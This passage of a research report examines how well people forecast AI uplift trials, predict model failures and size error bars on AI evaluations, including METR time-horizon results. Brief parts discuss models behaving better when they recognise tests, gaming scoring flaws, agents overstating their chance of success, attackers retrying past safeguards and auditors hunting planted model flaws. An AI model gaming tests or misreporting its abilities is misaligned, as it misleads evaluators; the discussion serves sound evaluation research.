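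Forecasters may have trusted benchmark scores too much. Before the trial, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). But a novice has to ask the right question, notice a bad answer and do the work by hand. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models also frequently gave incorrect advice. Models from 2026 do better, so the 5.2% result is a poor guide to what novices could achieve with current ones.

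### The forecasters' ranges

Besides medians, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts at several percentiles. Parry and colleagues scored these for 12 questions with known outcomes, using a rule similar to the interval score. The 15 people with the best scores were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. None of the 17 virologists made the top 15, which would happen by chance only about 1.5% of the time. However, Parry and colleagues used the scores to rank people and didn't report coverage, so we can't tell whether the virologists' ranges were too narrow.

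Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and answered again. They now predicted that if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, 7% of the AI group would succeed. The middle half of their forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77, five successes is the only result in that range. Even if the true rate were exactly 7%, that result would occur less than one time in five.

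The 6% to 7.5% range shows how much the forecasters disagreed, and each of them may have been much less certain than the range suggests. Anyone who treated it as a 50% range for the next trial would be badly overprecise. Seeing the same result and each other's predictions gave the forecasters good reason to converge on their best guesses, but it didn't make the next group of 77 novices any more predictable.

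Their views on the danger changed less. After learning the results, 26 people lowered their estimate of the chance that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, while 30 left theirs unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That could be a reasonable response to one trial of mid-2025 models that tested only one of the ways AI might add to the risk.

### Experienced software developers

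METR ran the second trial between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers to do 246 real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They chose at random, with equal odds, whether the developer could use AI on each task, then compared how long the two sets of tasks took.

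| Who | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecast | 39% less time |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | 38% less time |
| The developers, forecast | 24% less time |
| The developers, estimate afterwards | 20% less time |
| **Measured effect** | **19% more time (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% more)** |

With only 16 developers, the measured effect is imprecise, but every forecast in the table is far outside its confidence interval. A simple comparison of average times would put the forecasts even further off, because it shows tasks taking 34% longer when developers could use AI. The 19% figure is lower because it adjusts for those tasks happening to be slightly harder.

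Forecasters' ranges should have allowed for the trial's imprecision. Even someone who knew that AI cut completion times by 24% should have given a 90% range of about 13% to 33% less time for this trial's result. Nobody knew the true effect, so a forecaster's range should have been wider still. To include the actual result, a 90% range around the developers' forecast would have had to run from about 51% less time to 19% more.

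Some of the experts might have given ranges that wide, but Becker and colleagues asked them only to predict the study's own estimate as a single number, and paid them up to $50 or $100 depending on how close they were. The payment gave the experts a reason to think hard about their best guess, but no reason to reveal how unsure they were. Their forecasts therefore show that they greatly overestimated AI's usefulness, but can't be used to measure overprecision.

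The developers were better at comparing tasks than at judging AI's overall effect on their speed. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks done with AI and 0.59 for those done without it. AI also slowed them down less on tasks where they had predicted larger gains, and not at all on tasks where they expected to save at least a third of the time. Much of their error was therefore shared across tasks, and a single correction could have reduced it.

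Finishing the work barely changed the developers' minds. A developer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never finds out how long it would have taken the other way. The novices in the laboratory did revise their opinions between the second and eighth weeks. Those with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. A novice whose experiment keeps failing may get clearer feedback than a developer who finishes the task with or without AI.

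A confidence interval also doesn't account for some of the ways a trial can go wrong. In the LessWrong post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant reports not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The trial also lacked large, open-ended tasks, on which AI might have saved more time. This selection of tasks only partly excuses the experts, who had detailed information about the study's design and were predicting its result. It matters more to anyone who wants to know how AI affected the developers' work as a whole.

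### Newer tools and weaker measurements

METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI cut completion times by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more).

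These are probably underestimates. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Becker and colleagues think AI probably did speed up developers by then, but say their data are only very weak evidence of how much. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalyzes the data and finds a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial gain.

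The developers' original forecast of 24% less time was badly wrong for the tools of early 2025, but it is well inside the new interval for returning developers, so it may have been about right for tools released a few months later. A forecaster who is unsure how quickly AI is improving therefore needs a wider range even for a trial that starts next month, because a small error about when the tools will improve can mean predicting a speed-up when the trial finds a slowdown.

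Later evidence points to larger gains but is harder to compare with the forecasts. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, about 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording of the question. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the 2025 trial had been. METR (2026) also examined records of seven of its technical staff using a coding tool, and estimated that AI cut the time needed for the tasks where they used it by a factor of 1.5 to 13. It described this as a soft upper bound on the true benefit.

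In newer trials, no one has to work without AI. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models for the same eight-hour task. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This 1.8-fold speed-up is between two models, so it can't be compared with the 2025 forecasts, which were about working with AI versus without it.

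### Wrong direction, unknown width

Two forecasters can share a best guess but differ in how sure they are, as Ana and Ben did, so the medians from these trials can't show whether anyone's range was too narrow. A 90% range centred on the overall median of 27% would have contained the result for the laboratory's AI group if it ran from 5% to 49%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 13 points. Chance variation in a group of 77 contributes about 5 points, so a forecaster who gave that range would have had a standard deviation of about 12 points for the true success rate (13² = 5² + 12²). That much doubt would have been sensible, given that the superforecasters' median was 16% and the virologists' was 40%.

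The median forecast was too favourable to AI in both trials, but two trials don't establish a bias. If each median were independently as likely to be too high as too low, both would be too favourable to AI a quarter of the time. The error also may not be specific to AI. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments.

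Many benchmark forecasters made the opposite error and expected too little from AI, even in biology. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median respondent expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but models had already done so. Making all forecasts more optimistic, or all of them more pessimistic, would not have improved both the benchmark forecasts and the trial forecasts. A forecaster who predicts an uplift trial from expected benchmark scores may need to expect the model to score higher, but expect that score to help a person at a laboratory bench less.

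## Can people tell which tasks an AI system will fail?

A person who knows that a model gets 80% of questions right still doesn't know which 20% it will get wrong. Users need to predict which tasks a model will fail when they decide what to give it, and evaluators need to do so when they test a few tasks and draw conclusions about the rest. METR's 2025 trial with software developers showed that predicting an overall result and predicting results on single tasks are partly separate skills.

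### Generalising from one answer

People often try a model on a question or two and then decide what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step the human generalisation function. It gives the probability that a person who has seen a model's answer to one question assigns to the model answering another correctly. Someone might expect a model that can do college physics to manage elementary maths too, but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

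To measure this function, the researchers collected 18,972 examples from people on Prolific, a site that recruits survey participants. In each example, a participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

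For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing how an AI system answered one didn't change anyone's belief about whether it would answer the other correctly. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and asked participants about more of those. By BERT's estimates, people have a 46% chance of revising their belief after seeing a wrong answer and a 32% chance after seeing a right one. Both figures may be too high for ordinary pairs, because most of BERT's training data came from pairs the researchers had picked as likely to change beliefs. One participant explained a revision by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

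When people generalise in this way, a more capable model can give worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees that the first model is limited gives it only arithmetic, and every answer is right. The same user sees the second model do well and trusts it with all three subjects. If the subjects come up equally often, a third of its answers are wrong.

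Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models by scoring how well people's beliefs matched each model's answers:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, b is the person's belief that it would be correct, and α is the weight of a wrong answer relative to a right one. The researchers then rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. An α of 1 represents a user who relies on the model whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, and an α of 99 represents one who requires 99%.

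With the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of eight models (0.569) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the worst (0.466), but with the 99% threshold, GPT-4 had the worst score (0.379) and Alpaca the best (0.392). People more often see GPT-4 get the first question right, which makes them more confident about the second question even when GPT-4 gets it wrong.

The reversal is small. When wrong answers count 99 times as much, the score is close to the average doubt people had about answers that turned out to be wrong, so that doubt was roughly 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca. The beliefs were also BERT's estimates, not direct reports from people who had seen each model's answers. A user who required 99% confidence would hardly ever use a model that seemed about 60% likely to be right. The result is good evidence that people didn't foresee GPT-4's failures any better than a weaker model's,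 but not that cautious users should have preferred Alpaca.

### Judging AI by human difficulty

People make these mistakes partly because they expect AI to find the same things hard as humans do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 school maths problems. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of them right, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. But the 911 participants who predicted its answers expected it to do worse on problems that were harder for humans. Their expectations fell with difficulty about half as steeply as those of another group who predicted a person's answers.

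Participants also changed their minds most after seeing ChatGPT fail an easy problem or solve a hard one. That makes sense when judging a person, because someone who fails an easy problem will probably fail harder ones too. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expected an AI agent's abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

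Experience didn't fully correct this. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, participants made 60 choices between giving a problem to a human and giving it to the AI, and saw after each choice whether the answer was right. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was to use humans for the easy problems and AI for the hard ones, which would get 72% right if both kinds were equally common, compared with 66% for using AI for everything. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything, but only 15% did so when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

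How hard people find a task is still a useful guide to whether a model will fail across a wider range of tasks. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models on five kinds of task, including sums of up to 100 digits and science questions up to graduate level. The models generally made more errors on questions that people considered harder. But almost no level of difficulty was low enough for a user to safely assume the answer was right. For example, a model that can add 50-digit numbers may still fail to add 3913 and 92.

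Newer models can also fail at things people find easy. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the separate regions in an image. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%, although Fable 5 does very well on reasoning and coding tests. The study didn't include predictions of the models' scores, but anyone who expected the models to find the puzzles as easy as people did would have greatly overestimated them.

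A similar problem affects predictions of what an AI will choose. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people expected an AI's choices to resemble both their own and those of humans in general. An evaluator who predicts a model's behavior by imagining what a sensible person would do could make the same mistake.

### Trusting a particular answer

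Users can sometimes read a model's answer before deciding whether to rely on it. The model's wording could help them, because the probabilities that language models assign to possible answers contain some information about whether the answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared those probabilities with people's confidence in the same answers. In the first experiment, 122 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

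The researchers measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share that were correct:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose a person rates ten answers. They are 90% sure of six, of which four are right, and 60% sure of the other four, of which three are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 23.3 and 15 percentage points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 23.3 + 0.4 × 15 = 20 points. The person's average confidence is 78% and 70% of the answers are correct, a difference of 8 points. The calibration error is larger because overconfidence in the first group doesn't cancel out underconfidence in the second.

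In a second experiment, the researchers had the model phrase its explanations as unsure, somewhat sure or sure, and showed them to 179 other people. The last column of the table uses only the cases where the phrasing matched the probability the model assigned to its answer.

| Model | Error of the model's own probabilities | People's error, default explanations | People's error, matched explanations |
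|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 15.0 points |
| PaLM 2 | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 22.5 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 11.1 points |

With default explanations, people were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would be more confident in the right one only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The models' own probabilities would be higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. Matched explanations raised people's figure to between 65% and 69%.

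Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, compared with nine for answers that included only a phrase such as "I am not sure". Across the three models, people picked out right answers 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with only the phrase, a difference that could be due to chance.

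Part of people's apparent overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the chosen questions right, compared with 85% of the full set, so someone who correctly believed that it usually gets 85% right would look 22 points too confident. The choice of questions can't explain the results for PaLM 2, which had the largest human calibration error even though it did almost equally well on the chosen questions (50%) and the full set (51%).

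The benefit of matched explanations is also less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers selected the matching cases afterwards, so nobody used a system that matched its wording to its confidence throughout. They also used the same ratings to choose the cut-offs between "unsure", "somewhat sure" and "sure". For GPT-3.5, the average error across all the cut-offs they tried was 20.3 points, which is better than 26.4 but worse than 15.0.

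People may trust AI systems' default answers too much because they treat the absence of expressed doubt as a sign of certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable* by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), 25 people saw the openings of answers to difficult trivia questions and chose whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on answers with no expression of confidence or doubt nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that began with a phrase like "I'm sure". The models studied rarely expressed uncertainty unless prompted to.

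Most participants in these experiments were members of the public who gave a probability for a single answer. The results show that people can be badly miscalibrated about AI, but they can't establish on their own that professional evaluators are overprecise. One reason is that overconfidence in a single answer can come from overrating the model as well as from overprecision. Professionals may also know the models better and can run more tests, although subject knowledge didn't help much in Steyvers and colleagues' study. Among people who judged GPT-3.5's answers, calibration error was 28.9 points for those who rated their own knowledge of the topic highly and 29.2 points for the others.

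### Are better models easier to predict?

A user who guesses that a very good model will succeed will usually be right, but the model's failures are harder to pick out because they are rare. Suppose a user flags 60% of the tasks a model will fail and 20% of the tasks it will complete. If the model fails half of all tasks, 75% of the flagged tasks are real failures. If it fails only 5%, about 14% are, even though the user's judgement is just as good.

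Research on older models suggests that judgement may also get worse. Zhou and colleagues studied 32 models and found that GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The more advanced models also declined to answer less often and gave more plausible but wrong answers, and human checkers often missed the errors. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites a test by Carlini in which people predicted GPT-4's performance only slightly better than chance.

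People can learn some of a model's weaknesses. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language processing and their friends, whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 questions. They then taught the participants descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and asked again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at anticipating its errors. But on questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they applied descriptions that didn't fit. The study also had no comparison group that answered twice without the teaching, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

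A better model may have fewer weaknesses that are easy to teach. Stringham and colleagues sorted school maths problems into 49 skills and looked for skills on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%, so someone who had learned that weakness would still be unprepared for nearly nine in ten of its errors. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use if people can't tell where it is reliable.

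Few studies appear to have asked domain experts or AI researchers to predict current models' results task by task. The closest evidence is *SciPredict* (2026), in which experts and models predicted the outcomes of scientific experiments. The experts also rated how difficult each prediction was and how feasible it was to make without running the experiment. Models were more accurate on the predictions that experts rated as easier and more feasible, whereas the models' own stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The experts rated the questions and not the models, so this doesn't show whether they would have given good probabilities of the models' success. But it suggests that expert judgement can help identify where a model is likely to fail.

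Reading a model's written reasoning may help less than people might hope. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people tried to identify which parts of a model's reasoning a given step depended on. None got more than half of the questions right, and neither experience nor extra time made a clear difference.

Asking an AI agent how likely it is to succeed isn't a reliable substitute either. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* that some agents estimated a 77% chance of success but succeeded only 22% of the time. Agents' estimates before starting a task tended to separate successes from failures better than their reviews of the finished work, though the difference wasn't always significant. The agents were best calibrated when the researchers told them to look for bugs.

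## What do the error bars on AI test results leave out?

An evaluator who has tested a model no longer has to guess its score, but the score still needs a range. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. Evaluators usually report a 95% confidence interval, which a standard formula calculates from the results:

score ± 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) / number of questions)

For this model, the 95% confidence interval runs from 50.4% to 69.6%. If the evaluator repeatedly drew 100 new questions from the same pool and recalculated the interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's average success rate on the whole pool. A person's credible interval also has to allow for every other way the score could be misleading. An evaluator who treats the confidence interval as a credible interval assumes that only the random choice of questions could have made the score misleading,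 and will usually be overprecise.

A model can also get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. The interval includes this variation, and running each question more times narrows it, but only up to a point. METR runs each of its tasks six times, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on those, six runs per task would make the interval only 15% narrower than one run would, and unlimited runs would make it only 18% narrower, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the test. Someone who counted the six runs as six separate tasks would get an interval less than half as wide as it should be.

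### Small and clustered tests

The standard formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Many newer AI tests have few results to average, because good questions in specialised fields are expensive to write. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) cite a set of 75 machine learning competitions and a mathematics contest with 15 problems. They simulated tests of models whose true accuracy they knew, to check how often the intervals contained it. With 100 questions, 95% intervals missed the true accuracy 7.5% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

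The formula does worst when a model gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. It estimates uncertainty from the variation in the results, and a perfect score has no variation, so the interval has no width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian formula or the Wilson interval, which contains every success rate reasonably compatible with the score. The table compares the standard and Wilson intervals for a test with 20 questions.

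| Correct answers | Standard 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 38.5% to 81.5% | 38.7% to 78.1% |
| 19 of 20 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% |

If a model's true success rate is 95%, it will get a perfect score on a 20-question test 36% of the time, and the standard interval will then exclude the true rate. Over many such tests, the standard interval would contain the true rate only 64% of the time, compared with 92% for the Wilson interval.

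Intervals are also too narrow when questions come in groups, such as several questions about the same passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Suppose the 100 questions are split evenly among ten passages, and results within a passage have a correlation of 0.5. The test then provides about as much information as 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 18 independent questions. The interval around a score of 60% should extend 22.5 points to either side instead of 9.6, and the standard interval would contain the true score only about 60% of the time.

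*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a correction for groups of related questions. Bowyer and colleagues found that the corrected intervals were still too narrow for small tests, and that only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at every size they tried. That model had an advantage because the researchers generated the data from its own assumptions. When they changed some of those assumptions, its coverage was still generally at least as good as the standard formula's.

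Error bars can also be too wide. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* concludes that the published intervals for Meta's Llama 3 models were probably too narrow in some cases and too wide in others. An interval can be too wide when two models answer the same questions but are compared as if they had taken different tests. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right and another gets 70. The second model gets 16 right that the first missed, and misses six that the first got right. Treating the tests as separate gives the difference in scores an interval of −3 to 23 points, which includes zero. Comparing the models question by question narrows the interval to 1 to 19 points.

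### No failures in 300 tests

When a safety test finds no failures, the standard formula puts the failure rate between 0% and 0%. The number of trials gives a better upper bound. If each trial independently has a probability p of failing, the chance of no failures in 300 trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. If the true rate were any higher, the test would find at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 0.99% is the 95% upper bound. For n trials without a failure, this bound is approximately 3/n, or 1% for 300 trials.

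At a million uses a day, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far below this upper bound, or zero. The Bayesian formula that Bowyer and colleagues recommend initially treats all failure rates as equally likely. After 300 tests without a failure, it also gives an upper bound of about 1%, with a median of 0.23%, or 2,300 failures a day. To be 95% confident that failures will average no more than one a day, a developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

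The 1% bound depends on several assumptions:

- The test prompts are a random sample of what users will really ask.
- The outcomes are independent of one another.
- The model and its safeguards stay the same after the test.
- The graders notice every failure.

If the graders notice only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 2%. If the test prompts didn't include serious attempts to break the safeguard, the bound doesn't apply to users who make such attempts.

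People can easily write test prompts whose results aren't independent. Suppose a red-teamer thinks of 30 prompts and writes ten versions of each, for a total of 300. If the wording makes no difference, all ten versions pass or fail together, and there are only 30 independent results. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 9.5%, which allows 95,000 failures a day. If the wording matters a little, the bound is somewhere between 1% and 9.5%. Running one prompt 300 times would put an upper bound of about 1% on that prompt's failure rate, but would provide almost no evidence about other prompts.

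### Predicting rare failures from small tests

A model can pass a test and still have been close to failing it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that a model will respond to each test prompt with the unwanted behavior, then uses these probabilities to predict failures in a much larger deployment. A prompt with a probability of 0.1% will almost always look safe if the tester runs it once, but the tester can detect the risk by sampling many responses or by using the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs.

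The researchers then estimate how much worse the worst prompt gets as the number of prompts grows. They found that −ln p, where p is the worst prompt's failure probability, tends to shrink by about the same factor each time the number of prompts rises tenfold. If p is 0.01% for the worst of 100 prompts and 0.1% for the worst of 1,000, it would be about 0.6% for the worst of 10,000.

| Number of prompts | −ln p for the worst prompt | p |
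|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (predicted) | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (predicted) | 3.89 | 2% |

Each value of −ln p is 0.75 times the one above it. The tester can use 1,000 prompts, none of which is likely to fail on a single run, to predict that 100,000 prompts will include one that fails about one time in 50. The real method fits the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test rather than to just two points.

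Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Anthropic models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true probability. A developer whose test of that size predicts 1% could therefore treat 0.1% to 10% as roughly an 86% range.

The predictions were less accurate across all the test sizes, which went down to 100 prompts. Over that whole range, 72% of predictions were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same predictions, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method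 that fits a bell curve to all the prompts' scores instead of using only the worst ones.

The tests also favoured the method, because the small and large sets of prompts came from the same source. Real attackers change their approach when one fails, which a trend fitted to fixed prompts doesn't account for. Most of the experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is quick to calculate but only a proxy for whether it would give useful instructions. Hughes and colleagues, whose work Jones and colleagues cite, extrapolated over the number of attempts instead and found that the share of prompts that get past a model's safeguards rises predictably as attackers retry.

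### Errors that more questions can't fix

Adding questions reduces sampling error, but not errors that affect the whole test. Suppose the evaluator of the model that scored 60% thinks other problems could have shifted the score by 8 points in either direction (one standard deviation). Sampling error has a standard deviation of 4.9 points, so the combined 95% range should extend 18 points to either side instead of 10. With 10,000 questions, the standard interval would extend only 1 point to either side, but the evaluator's range should still extend 16.

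Error bars don't account for weak capability elicitation, where the evaluator's prompts, tools or training fail to draw out the model's best performance. METR tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses the software that gives the model its tools, and fixes failures that have nothing to do with ability. It then runs the main test and checks whether the model had enough room to finish its work. An evaluator who skips these steps may get a score that is far too low and a confidence interval centred on that score. METR also checks for scores that are too high because the model exploited a flaw in the scoring.

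Flawed questions are common even in carefully built tests, as the errors in FrontierMath showed. When METR (2026) revised its collection of 170 tasks in January, it removed 15 and updated 53, which together make up 40% of the collection. Some updates only corrected the estimate of how long a person would need, but these matter too because that estimate is part of METR's results.

Leaked questions usually make a score too high. Suppose a model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, including all 10 that appeared in its training data. It got 50 of the 90 new questions right, so its success rate on new material is about 56% instead of 60%. If 50 questions had leaked and the model had answered all of them correctly, it would have got only 10 of the 50 new ones right, or 20%.

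The zero-failure bound is especially unreliable for models that behave differently when tested. Suppose that after 300 clean tests, an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the model recognises tests and behaves better in them. If it does, the results are no evidence about real use, and the evaluator has to fall back on an earlier belief, such as a 50% chance that the failure rate is below 1%. The evaluator's confidence that the rate is below 1% should then be 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%. Even three million clean tests couldn't raise it above 95% unless they also made test recognition less likely.

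Test tasks may also differ from the work people want done. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Error bars on the index could not have shown this, because the index measures only benchmark performance.

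### The case of METR's time horizon

All of these problems can affect METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. To find the length of task that a model completes half the time, its 50% horizon, METR times skilled people on its tasks, runs the model on them, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

ln(odds of success) = β × ln(horizon / human time)

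Here β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who abandoned a forecast because of this model, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR had few long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take a person instead of timing anyone. METR later warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with those tasks, so the upper part of the interval means little.

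METR published new results in November 2026 (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal gives no interval for that figure and adds that most of the human times in the new collection are estimates.

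METR's original analysis treats the time each task takes a human as exactly known. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for random error in these times makes the confidence intervals only 14% wider. But if the times were all too long or all too short, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could become 5 or 28 hours. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed would lengthen the horizons by 28% to 47%.

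The rate of progress is more certain than the horizons themselves. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't affect how fast the horizons grow. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, which could distort the growth rate too.

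METR's formula also assumes that every tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans is an equal increase in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

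METR acknowledges how little its intervals cover. Its tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people it times are new to the project, so they probably take longer than someone who does that work every day. METR found that AI systems succeed substantially less often when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and general computer use, though with less reliable data. The calculation itself can also be wrong. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its analysis that had affected its published measurements.

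In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the author and investor Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap between test results and real work. He compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. By comparison, the top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is only about 12 times the bottom.

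Those ratios are rough. Naam estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on Epoch's index, so part of the gap could come from that conversion. Employees may also give AI some tasks that nobody could complete, which would make the internal horizons look too short. But even if Naam's ratios are several times too large, someone who uses METR's chart to predict how much real work a model can do needs a much wider range than the chart's error bars.

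METR has started to test this kind of work directly. According to Faisal, in some of METR's November tasks, models designed AI evaluations for METR's research, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. There are only a few such tasks, so it is hard to predict from them how quickly models will improve.

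## How sure are red-teamers and auditors, and how often are they right?

Error bars describe only the test. Red-teamers and auditors often have to judge what the test means for a system's safety, and how sure to be. No published study appears to have asked either group for ranges before anyone knew the answers and then counted how many ranges contained them. Their 80% ranges could contain the right answer as rarely as the finance chiefs' did (36% of the time) or as often as those in the AI Digest survey did (77%). The existing evidence is mostly about whether evaluators reach the right verdict, how often they agree, and how they word their conclusions.

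### Searching for a planted flaw

In a blind auditing exercise, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw, and auditors try to find it without knowing what it is. The researchers know the answer, so they can mark the auditors right or wrong, which is rarely possible with a real system.

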